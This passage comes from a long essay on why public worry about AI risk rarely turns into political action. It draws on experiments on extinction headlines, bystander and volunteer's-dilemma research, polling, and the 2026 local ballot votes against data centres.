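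Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, another read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines and texts were based on real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

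Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Across the three experiments, Hoes and Gilardi used three kinds of question. "Capability" questions asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" questions asked how likely the outcome was within ten years, and "impact" questions asked how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's answers. With 69 hypotheses, some would appear to be supported by chance, so the last column gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests. A result counts as statistically significant if this value is below 0.05.

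| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
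| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines modestly increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms also rose, though only one of the increases was statistically significant. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. After reading about extinction, participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

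The exception is the May experiment, in which people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, and it didn't recur in June. The June figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely in that experiment. The May result may have been a fluke, or it may reflect differences in design, since half of the May participants were British and each person rated only one statement of each kind, whereas June participants rated them all.

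Still, the experiments can't settle how worry about AI competes with other worries, partly because people read five headlines once and answered questions straight away. Months of news about extinction might take up space that newspapers would otherwise give to biased algorithms, and these experiments can't detect that. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

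The questions also measured people's beliefs about AI rather than their anxiety. The worry budget is strictly about emotion, so these experiments tested it only if beliefs about risk rise and fall with worry.

The most important limit is that both kinds of danger came from AI. A headline about AI killing everyone may remind readers of deepfakes and lost jobs, which also involve AI, but it would not remind them of the price of food. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how important other societal issues were, and whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article doesn't report the results. Answers to the first question could show whether AI competes with unrelated issues, and the petition would measure political behaviour.

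Extinction warnings could still distract institutions from other AI harms, even if they don't distract individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the Zurich experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether the warnings affect what governments regulate, what funders pay for and which experts they listen to. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

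Critics claim that extinction warnings fuel hype and investment in AI, which draws effort away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this institutional argument into three claims: hype has grown, the warnings caused the growth, and the growth led people to neglect present harms. The second claim is the weakest, because the release of ChatGPT could have produced both the investment and the warnings. The argument is stronger when it concerns company executives, who could use their prominence in the debate to resist regulation and promote self-regulation.

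Events in late 2023 give mixed evidence on whether worry about extinction displaces worry about other harms from AI. President Biden's executive order on AI, five months after the extinction statement, covered discrimination, fraud and workers' rights as well as the most dangerous capabilities. Days later, the British government held an AI Safety Summit that focused on extreme risks. Neither event shows what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

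### AI against climate change, war and the cost of living

There is hardly any direct evidence on whether worry about unrelated problems reduces worry about AI. The closest is a 2023 survey that asked people to explain in their own words why they disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the answers from the 31% of the sample who disagreed into themes, and an answer could fit more than one.

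| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| Fears about AI are science fiction | 2.9% |

The 36% is a share of the minority who disagreed, or about 11% of everyone surveyed. The statement's wording probably encouraged this answer, since it puts AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to that comparison. But a good number of them brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. One wrote, "I think climate change is a closer problem." Younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to give other priorities as a reason (43% compared with 28%).

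These answers show people's priorities, not how much they can worry. A person who ranks nuclear war above AI may be quite worried about both, and Rethink Priorities points out that such people might still support action to reduce the risk from AI. The answers also don't show that people would care more about AI if there were no war or climate change. Some respondents may have thought AI was harmless and named a more serious problem to make that point.

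The most common combination of reasons, given by about 8% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more and that AI wasn't yet a threat. These people ranked AI lower partly because it seemed further off, so in their case it is hard to separate competition between dangers from psychological distance.

The polls compared earlier are weak evidence against a limit on how much people can worry at once, because worry about AI rose or held steady in 2026 while the economy and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. But nobody knows how worried people would have been about AI in a calmer year. AI also became more capable and more prominent in the news, which could have raised worry enough to hide any drop caused by other concerns.

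An experiment could test this by adding a control group to Bostrom and colleagues' design. Some participants would answer questions about food prices, some about AI, and some about a neutral subject such as gardening. All would then rate their worry about AI and choose the issue that mattered most to their vote. If the food-price group chose AI less often than the gardening group but worried about it just as much, that would suggest the issues compete for attention rather than worry. If the food-price group also worried less about AI, that would give some support to the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, though the researchers would need to ask again a few weeks later to see whether the effect lasted.

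### Can one action use up the worry?

Weber also described a "single action bias", in which people who worry about a danger tend to take one step against it and then stop, even when further steps would make them safer. Her explanation is that the first step relieves the worry. Radiologists, for example, often stop searching an X-ray once they have found one abnormality. In the early 1990s, farmers who were concerned about global warming tended to change how they farmed, change how they sold their crops or lobby the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these.

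If the same is true of AI, someone who signs a petition against superintelligence may feel that the matter is dealt with and never write to a lawmaker. People could then be sincerely worried, act once and have little effect on politics. Campaigners often hope instead that agreeing to a small request prepares people for a larger one.

The evidence for the bias is suggestive at best. In the Argentine study, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or to insure their crops, but this could reflect the kind of farm they had. Campaigners for AI regulation could run a better test by inviting a random half of a mailing list to sign a petition, then asking everyone on the list a week later to phone their senator. If signing relieves worry, fewer people in the invited half should phone.

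## Do people leave AI risk for someone else to deal with?

People who worry about AI and have time and attention to spare may still leave the problem to others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and they have good evidence for it in emergencies where one person's help is enough, such as when a stranger has a seizure. Political action is different because a single letter to a senator seldom achieves much. No published study seems to have tested whether diffusion of responsibility keeps people from acting on AI.

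### The seizure experiment

The *New York Times* reported that 38 witnesses had done nothing to help Kitty Genovese, and commentators blamed apathy and city life. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) suspected that each witness had held back because others were there.

Researchers recruited 72 psychology students at New York University and put each one alone in a small room to discuss personal problems with other students over an intercom that let only one person speak at a time. The other voices were in fact recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Some students believed that only they could hear him, while others believed that one or four other people were also listening. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

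| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported it before the voice cut off | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

In Darley and Latané's experiment, all the students who thought they alone could hear someone having a seizure eventually reported it, but only 62% of those who thought four others were also listening did. The researchers suggested that when others are present, people feel less responsible for helping, expect less blame if nobody helps, and may assume that someone has already gone for help.

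Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still torn over whether to help and hadn't decided against it. Scores for alienation and for acceptance of social responsibility didn't predict who helped. So people who tell a pollster that AI frightens them may be sincere even if they then do nothing.

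A larger group has more people who might help, which can make up for each one's hesitation. If each of *n* listeners helps with probability *P*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*. At the rates in the table, the victim's chance of getting help by the time his voice cut off would have been 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. But five listeners would have been slower to help. Darley and Latané calculated that a lone listener would have helped within 45 seconds about half the time, and a group of five not at all.

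### What later studies changed

Later research found no evidence that so many people had stood by while Genovese died. The laboratory effect has held up better. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect.

The bystander effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Reynolds describes an earlier experiment by Fischer in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, but only 6% of those sitting with someone else did. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues argue that this is because people recognise dangerous emergencies as real faster and more clearly.

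The bystander effect may persist for AI risk even when the danger is human extinction. If people overcome the effect only when an emergency is clear, they are unlikely to overcome it here, because specialists themselves disagree about whether there is an emergency.

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%. Even a calming gesture counted as intervening. On average, just under four of the 16 bystanders intervened, so roughly three quarters of them did nothing. The victims still usually got help, because a few people can be enough to intervene in a street fight.

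### Duty, free-riding and powerlessness

Diffusion of responsibility is only one reason people leave a job to others. Some feel responsible but free-ride, saving themselves the trouble because they expect someone else to act, and others doubt that they can make a difference. AI companies may do something like free-riding if each waits for the others to slow down first. These three reasons call for different remedies, and campaigners who choose the wrong one could make matters worse.

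| Reason for inaction | What the person thinks | What should help | Likely effect of hearing that many others are acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | This is no more my job than anyone else's | Asking a particular person to do a particular thing | Less action |
| Free-riding | Someone else will do it, so I needn't | Making the act easier, or showing that too few people are doing it | Less action |
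| Low perceived efficacy | It would make no difference | Evidence that similar acts have worked | More action |

Researchers have found it hard to tell why bystanders fail to help, because one who feels no duty and one who is waiting for somebody else both do nothing. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, used timing to separate the two. In his laboratory game, a "victim" kept losing money until another participant paid a fixed cost to stop the loss. If people feel less responsible in a group, they should be less likely to help but have no reason to delay. If they are hoping that somebody else will pay, they should wait and then help.

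Most participants helped at once when they were the only possible helper. When there were two, most waited several seconds, and when there were four they waited longer. Campos-Mercade concluded that free-riding explained the delay. Everyone knew exactly how much the victim was losing, so nobody could have been waiting to see whether the need was real. About 30% of participants never helped. Victims with more potential helpers were nevertheless more likely to get help, and got it sooner, probably because a larger group was more likely to include someone willing to help.

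Outside the laboratory, it is often less clear that diffusion of responsibility explains the bystander effect. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) notes that bystanders in some situations said afterwards that they hadn't expected anyone else to step in. The effect also appears where nobody needs help, such as when people could take a free coupon from a limited supply, so diffusion of responsibility can't be the whole explanation.

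### The volunteer's dilemma

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described free-riding with a game called the volunteer's dilemma. Each of *n* people decides whether to act without knowing what the others will do. Everyone gains a benefit *b* if at least one person acts, and nobody gains anything otherwise. Anyone who acts gives up an amount *c*, which is smaller than *b*.

People who act are sure of *b* − *c*. People who don't act gain *b* only if at least one of the other *n* − 1 does. Suppose everyone acts with the same probability *p*. The game is in equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing their own behaviour, when both choices are worth the same:

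*b* − *c* = *b* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)]

This simplifies to (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*, so the chance that nobody in the group acts is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). If *c* is a tenth of *b*, the results are as follows.

| Group size | Chance that each person acts | Average number who act | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 8% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 10% |
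| 1,000 | 0.23% | 2.3 | 10% |

In a larger group, each person can rely more on the others and is less likely to volunteer. The extra people don't quite make up for this, so the chance that nobody volunteers rises from 1% in a group of two to about 10% in a group of a hundred, and then hardly changes. The average number of volunteers is 2.3 whether the group has a hundred people or a thousand.

In large groups, people volunteer much more often than theory predicts. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia played the volunteer's dilemma once for money, in groups of 3, 15, 39 and about 100. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of three and 21% in the group of about 100, where the theory predicts less than 1%. Every group of 15 or more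 had at least one volunteer, but only 67% of the groups of three did at the lower cost, and 41% at the higher.

Some people may not leave a problem to others because they like to be the one who helps. In an experiment in *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), every member of a group except one received $10. Any of the others could give up $1 or $4 to let the unlucky member have the rest of a $10 bonus, and only the first volunteer had to pay. Between 15% and 36% of participants volunteered at the first possible moment. When the group would learn who had paid, the share rose from 22% to 36% if helping cost $1, but only from 15% to 19% if it cost $4. Bergstrom and colleagues concluded that such people are enough to overcome free-riding "unless widespread participation is needed".

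### Why one volunteer isn't enough in politics

Changing a law usually requires many people to act, unlike calling an ambulance, which one witness can do for everyone. If worried Americans volunteered as readily as the people in Kopányi-Peuker's largest groups, more than 30 million of them would have acted on AI by now. The 2025 statement against superintelligence, which people anywhere could sign, drew 100,000 signatures in its first days.

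The researchers in these experiments asked each participant directly and required an answer within minutes, and participants knew that a single volunteer was certain to succeed. Citizens have none of these advantages, and the lack of certainty that one person's action will succeed may matter most.

Suppose a senator will back a bill only if at least 1,000 constituents write, and 100,000 constituents are worried enough to consider it. One person's letter changes the result only if exactly 999 others write. If each of the others has a 1% chance of writing, the chance that exactly 999 do is about 1.3%. If each has a 0.8% chance, about 800 will write, and one more letter will almost certainly make no difference. People who work this out can reasonably feel powerless, even though the group could easily succeed.

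Real senators don't have a fixed threshold, and each letter may make them slightly more willing to act. People who care about everyone the bill would protect, not just themselves, could also think a 1.3% chance is well worth a letter. But the example shows how free-riding and low efficacy can merge in politics, because a letter is futile if too few other people write and unnecessary if enough do.

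People can also be more willing to volunteer when more volunteers are needed. Kopányi-Peuker cites a study by Murnighan and colleagues that found this among students when group size stayed the same. The scenarios were hypothetical, so nobody paid anything.

Another solution is for people who can act easily to do the work. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* describes a field experiment in which people heard someone fall from a ladder. When someone else was present, trained nurses were as likely to help as people who were alone, while students were less likely to. AI researchers and professional campaigners are in a similar position to the nurses because they know the subject and whom to contact, so ordinary citizens might reasonably leave the lobbying to them. That would work if lawmakers wanted expert advice, but experts can't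 provide the thousands of votes that lawmakers worry about.

### What people think others believe and do

Feeling powerless may make people less willing to act. In an experiment in *Individualist–Collectivist Differences in Climate Change Inaction*, participants who read information that made climate change seem intractable were more reluctant to take climate-friendly action than those who read something neutral. The two groups didn't differ significantly on the related beliefs that the researchers measured, so hopelessness seems to explain the reluctance. A warning that AI will probably kill everyone could have the same effect if it doesn't include anything people can do about it.

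The evidence about people's sense of duty is more limited. Spence and colleagues found that Britons who saw climate change as mainly a problem for developing countries were more willing to save energy. A sense of duty may explain this, but they didn't ask about responsibility directly.

Whether people feel able to change anything also depends on how many allies they think they have, and Americans are bad at judging this. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 adults to estimate what share of the country was worried about climate change and what share supported particular policies, then compared the guesses with national polls that described the policies in the same way.

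| View | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Renewable energy projects on public land | 80% | 43% |
| A carbon tax returned to the public through tax breaks | 67% | 37% |
| Electricity entirely from renewable sources | 66% | 40% |
| The Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Between 79% and 88% of people underestimated support, depending on the question, and the average guess was too low in every state and every demographic group. Supporters who believe they are in the minority may keep quiet, which makes support look even less common. Unlike diffusion of responsibility, this pluralistic ignorance can silence people who feel a strong duty to act.

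Some of the error may arise because people commonly misjudge proportions. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes surveys by Kevin Tiede and colleagues of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. Respondents tended to guess too low when the true share was large and too high when it was small. But that can't easily explain why Sparkman's respondents estimated a two-thirds majority at less than half.

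Tiede's surveys also show that people overestimate how much others do. When participants could donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, 37% said they were willing and 4% did. The average guess was that 34% had said yes and 23% had donated. People who think nearly a quarter of the population donates have less reason to donate themselves, so this mistake should encourage free-riding.

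In two of their surveys, Tiede and colleagues told some participants that only 4% had donated and others that 68% were willing to contribute. Hearing the 68% figure made people say they were more willing to contribute themselves, but neither figure had an obvious effect on donations. If people had been holding back because they thought enough others were donating, hearing the 4% figure should have increased donations. Perhaps it also made donating seem unusual, and the two effects cancelled out.

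Most other recent tests of such corrections have also had disappointing results. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries, who underestimated the share with pro-climate views by 7.5 to 20.8 percentage points. Telling people the true figure had little effect, apart from making them very slightly more willing to voice their own opinion. The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little* describes a German study in which learning of wide support made climate policies seem more politically feasible, but the effect was small and soon faded.

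One American experiment had a better result. According to The Nation (2025), participants guessed that 61% of people thought citizens should try to fight the climate crisis, and those who learned that the true figure was 79% donated $16 more on average. They were dividing a sum of cash, whereas Tiede's participants had to give up part of their household income. Knowing that others agree may therefore prompt people to act only when it costs them little.

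### Whom people hold responsible for AI

American voters spread responsibility for dealing with AI across several institutions. In a May 2026 survey of 1,002 registered voters, Fox News (2026) found that 54% thought the technology industry should have "a great deal of responsibility", 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of state governments. These shares add up to 144%, so at least a fifth of respondents gave that much responsibility to more than one of the three.

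People answer differently when they must choose. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that in December 2025, 28% of voters wanted the industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first only because the 61% who chose government were split among three options. In a June 2026 Verasight survey, 49% said the government should have the final say when it disagrees with an AI company about safety, and 16% said the company should.

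Many people don't trust the institutions they want to act. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters don't trust AI company leaders to decide in society's interest. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that most people in every age group had this doubt, though Republicans were divided. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. AP-NORC's poll showed that many people also trust neither party on the issue.

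People can consistently hold companies responsible and distrust them. Someone who says the industry should have a great deal of responsibility may mean it should pay for the harm it does, without wanting it to write the rules.

Darley and Latané's bystanders could assume that someone was already helping. Few Americans seem to assume that about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. If people want the government to act but doubt that it will, they seem more likely to feel powerless than to be free-riding. None of these polls measured whether people also leave it to other citizens to press the government.

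These polls also didn't ask what ordinary people should do themselves. In focus groups about AI and work, people saw retraining as their own responsibility, so they don't leave every problem to someone else. But retraining protects a worker's own income, while the benefits of pressing for a safety law are shared with everyone.

There is also little evidence on whether people think they can influence AI. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. This suggests that many feel they lack control over things such as an employer's software or a phone's settings, but someone with no say in these could still believe that voters can make Congress regulate AI companies.

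### What nobody has tested on AI

There seems to be no study of whether people feel less duty to act on AI when they think more people could act. The closest research on mobilisation, by Trippenbach and colleagues, compared messages about different harms. It didn't vary the number of other people who might respond, so the poor result for messages about extinction could reflect disbelief or hopelessness as easily as diffusion of responsibility.

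There also seems to be no survey that asks Americans how many other Americans worry about AI. If they underestimate this as much as they underestimate worry about climate change, they would guess that a little over 40% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, when 64% do. The error could be smaller, because AI divides the parties less than climate change does and people may hear less disagreement about it. Even if the error were as large, the climate experiments suggest that correcting it would change what people are willing to say more than what they do.

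A campaign could separate the explanations by asking worried constituents to phone the same undecided senator, telling some that they are among 40 people it is contacting and others that they are among 40,000. If people leave the job to others, whether from a weaker sense of duty or to save themselves the trouble, a smaller share of the second group should phone. If they hold back because they feel powerless, a larger share should, since 40,000 calls might change a senator's mind and 40 probably wouldn't. Similar rates would be harder to interpret because the two effects could cancel out, so the campaign would also have to ask people whether they felt responsible and whether they thought the calls would work.

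## Why have data centres moved voters more than warnings of extinction?

Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, took it upon themselves to oppose a planned data centre after their city council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for it in February 2026. They needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a public vote and had filed 1,529 by 20 March, according to *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, a page on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections. The number filed was nearly half the number of people who had voted in the city's last election for governor. In *Data Center Doldrums*, the pollster Alex Lundry (2026) writes that the developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but about 80% of voters still voted to overturn the rezonings on 3 November.

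Warnings of extinction have produced open letters and small marches, but nothing like the opposition to data centres. A proposed data centre differs from an AI catastrophe in every way that the psychological explanations treat as important. It is nearby, it adds to worries people already have, and residents know which council approved it. The opponents' success therefore fits all three explanations, but it is weaker evidence for them than it seems, because most of these people were probably not voting about AI.

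### What people voted on

On 3 November, the side that wanted to limit data centres won 40 of 41 local contests, according to Ballotpedia's count (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*).

| What the measure would have done | Contests | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
| Ban large data centres, or all with a few exceptions | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
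| Pause development for six months | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| Require zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin | Passed |
| Express opposition, without binding anyone | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
| Express support, without binding anyone | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Failed |
| Allow a particular site or agreement | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Failed |
| Require a review of certain large developments | 1 | North Dakota | Failed |

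Most of the results weren't close. Lundry counted 47 measures on the same day because he included more from Maine and elsewhere, and he found that the restrictive side won 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88% of more than 10,000 ballots favoured restriction, and in Alhambra, a Californian city of 80,000, 83% of voters chose to secure an existing ban.

Harwood, North Dakota, was the only exception. Lundry reports that roughly three quarters of the 430 people who voted there rejected a rule requiring the town to get an outside review and hear from the public before approving any big industrial project. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, presents Harwood as the one town that voted in favour of data centres. That may overstate the result, since Lundry classes the measure among those whose text never mentioned data centres.

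Votes earlier in the year went the same way. *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reports that Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14%, although at least one project was nearly ready to build. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that voters had favoured limits in 46 of the 47 measures decided that year by 13 November.

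The run ended on 1 December in Clarksville, Arkansas, where voters let the local government issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). McCauley points out that they were voting on the project's financing, not directly on whether it would go ahead.

Opposition is also common in places that held no vote. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that in a March 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten adults opposed building an AI data centre in their area. 48% were strongly opposed and only 7% strongly in favour. CBS News exit polls found that big majorities of voters, nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed one in their community. Lundry gives the national figure as 76%, including 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans.

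People don't need to know much about data centres to oppose them. In June, CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported that few people claimed to know a lot about the subject. In September, Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reported that opinion had worsened since January, but that many people were still unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them. If unfamiliarity didn't stop people from opposing data centres, it can't be the whole reason they don't act on the risk of AI catastrophe.

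### How a data centre differs from a catastrophe

| | A proposed data centre | An AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | A known site, with building due soon | No known place or date, and many people doubt it will happen |
| Competition with other worries | Adds to worry about household bills | Has to outrank bills, war and health care |
| Responsibility | A named developer and a council that residents elect | Several companies and governments, most of which no single voter elects |
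| What one vote does | Can help settle a rezoning or a ban | Helps to elect one lawmaker among hundreds |

Distance could explain the voting patterns well. In a Stockton University poll that Lundry describes, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. On 3 November the restrictive side averaged 79% of the vote on specific projects, compared with 57%, even excluding Harwood, on procedural rules such as requiring a public vote on big developments. Construal level theory predicts this, since people can picture a building more easily than a procedure.

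A simpler explanation is that a data centre's noise and water use fall on its neighbours, while people everywhere can use the AI that runs in it. A resident might therefore oppose one next door and accept one in the next state, however vividly they picture both. Extinction would affect people wherever they live, so their objections to nearby data centres are weak evidence about whether making extinction feel closer would lead them to act.

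The worry budget matters less for data centres because people connect them with a worry they already have. Lundry argues that a data centre is the one part of the squeeze on household budgets that people can see and vote down, whereas nobody can vote down the price of groceries. In Wilmington, data centres also did not have to compete with other issues, because the rezonings had their own lines on the ballot. A voter choosing a senator has to weigh AI against health care and the Iran war. But someone who thought data centres the tenth most important issue in the country could still vote against the rezonings without giving up anything on the other nine.

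It is also clearer who is responsible for a data centre, because a council votes on the rezoning at a public meeting and its members live in the town. In *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that a review of hundreds of local government meetings found that 90% of public comments on new projects were negative. Speaking at a meeting takes more time and nerve than answering a poll, so these comments are stronger evidence of commitment, although people who are content with a project have little reason to attend.

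Residents also had reason to think officials wouldn't solve the problem. Lundry cites a survey by the polling firm TrueDot.ai in which 28% of registered voters said "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centres themselves. In Ashville, Ohio, about 80% of voters rejected the village's deal with the developer EdgeConneX for two data centres and a gas plant.

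Ballot measures also need few volunteers. Some residents do the tedious work of collecting signatures, but once they have enough, everyone else only has to vote. In Clarksville, 425 signatures were enough to put each bond ordinance on the ballot. A campaign for a federal AI law can't divide the work this way because the United States has no national referendum.

A single vote is also more likely to matter in a small place. Sprigg Township, Ohio, adopted zoning, its only way to get a say over a planned data centre, with 53% of 627 ballots. If each of the others had been equally likely to vote yes or no, one more voter would have had about a 3% chance of deciding the result. In a House district with 300,000 voters, the same calculation gives about 0.15%, and the winner would be only one of 435 representatives. The real chances are lower in both cases because few elections are expected to be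 this close.

But people also voted against data centres when little was at stake. Nine of Ballotpedia's 41 measures were non-binding, and Lundry found that the restrictive side did best on advisory questions, averaging 81%. Wilmington's voters voted against a project that had apparently already collapsed, though the rezoning could have let another developer build there. The size of a majority doesn't show how much effort voters would have made, and these questions required no extra trip because they appeared alongside the midterm races.

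### Were these votes about AI?

Most people who oppose data centres give reasons unrelated to the danger of AI. When TrueDot.ai asked what worried people about data centres, 23% picked higher electricity bills, 15% the harms of AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. OpenAI, which needs data centres, paid for that survey and benefits from the low figure for AI. But opponents in the Gallup poll also cited water and energy use, pollution and rising utility costs, according to The Decoder's *Americans would rather live next to a nuclear plant*. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and a fight that Black environmental organisers had been waging for years.

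"Harms of AI" could also mean lost jobs or deepfakes, so fewer than 15% of respondents can have had catastrophe as their main worry about data centres. The results don't show whether any of the others had it as a secondary worry.

Gallup found that 71% of Americans object to an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant, The Decoder reports. If fear of disaster were what made people reject a building nearby, we would expect more of them to object to the nuclear plant, since Chernobyl is so widely known. Opposition to data centres probably has more to do with ordinary costs and with who profits.

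The places that voted had also selected themselves. A measure reached the ballot only if officials put it there or if residents organised and the law let them proceed. Ballotpedia's page, as it stood in April 2026, describes several attempts that went wrong:

- In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed.
- In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents couldn't force a vote on a tax incentive for a data centre.
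- In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the ordinance that residents wanted to overturn, so there was nothing left to vote on.
- In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land.

Self-selection probably didn't inflate the winning margins much, since the restrictive side's 73% of the local vote is close to the 76% of voters nationwide who told CBS they opposed a data centre in their community. But self-selection does affect estimates of how often people act. The United States has more than 38,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, and fewer than 50 voted on data centres in 2026. Most of the others had no project to vote on, so we can't count them as places where people failed to act. But counting only the places that held a vote leaves out towns like Joplin, where the effort to get one failed.

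The closeness of 73% and 76% also suggests that the attitude-behaviour gap nearly disappears when an issue appears on the ballot. People who said they were against data centres voted against them because doing so took no extra effort. Most Americans have had no such easy way to act on extinction risk. An advisory question on banning superintelligence, like those on data centres in Illinois, would make the comparison fairer. If about two thirds voted for a ban, as polls suggest they might, a shortage of opportunities to act would explain more of the gap than psychology does. The result would still be weak evidence of commitment, since marking an advisory ballot is almost as easy as answering a pollster.

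The effect of data centres on people's choice of candidate is less certain. TrueDot.ai asked a random half of its 1,952 respondents how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all before asking how much, and 33% reported any influence. Many people evidently say an issue influenced their vote when the question assumes it did.

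### The message test: jobs first, extinction last

Campaigners were arguing about which dangers to talk about well before the midterms. Trippenbach and colleagues published their message test in November 2025. They work for the agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They believe the danger of extinction is real but argue that talking about it is a poor way to get the public to act.

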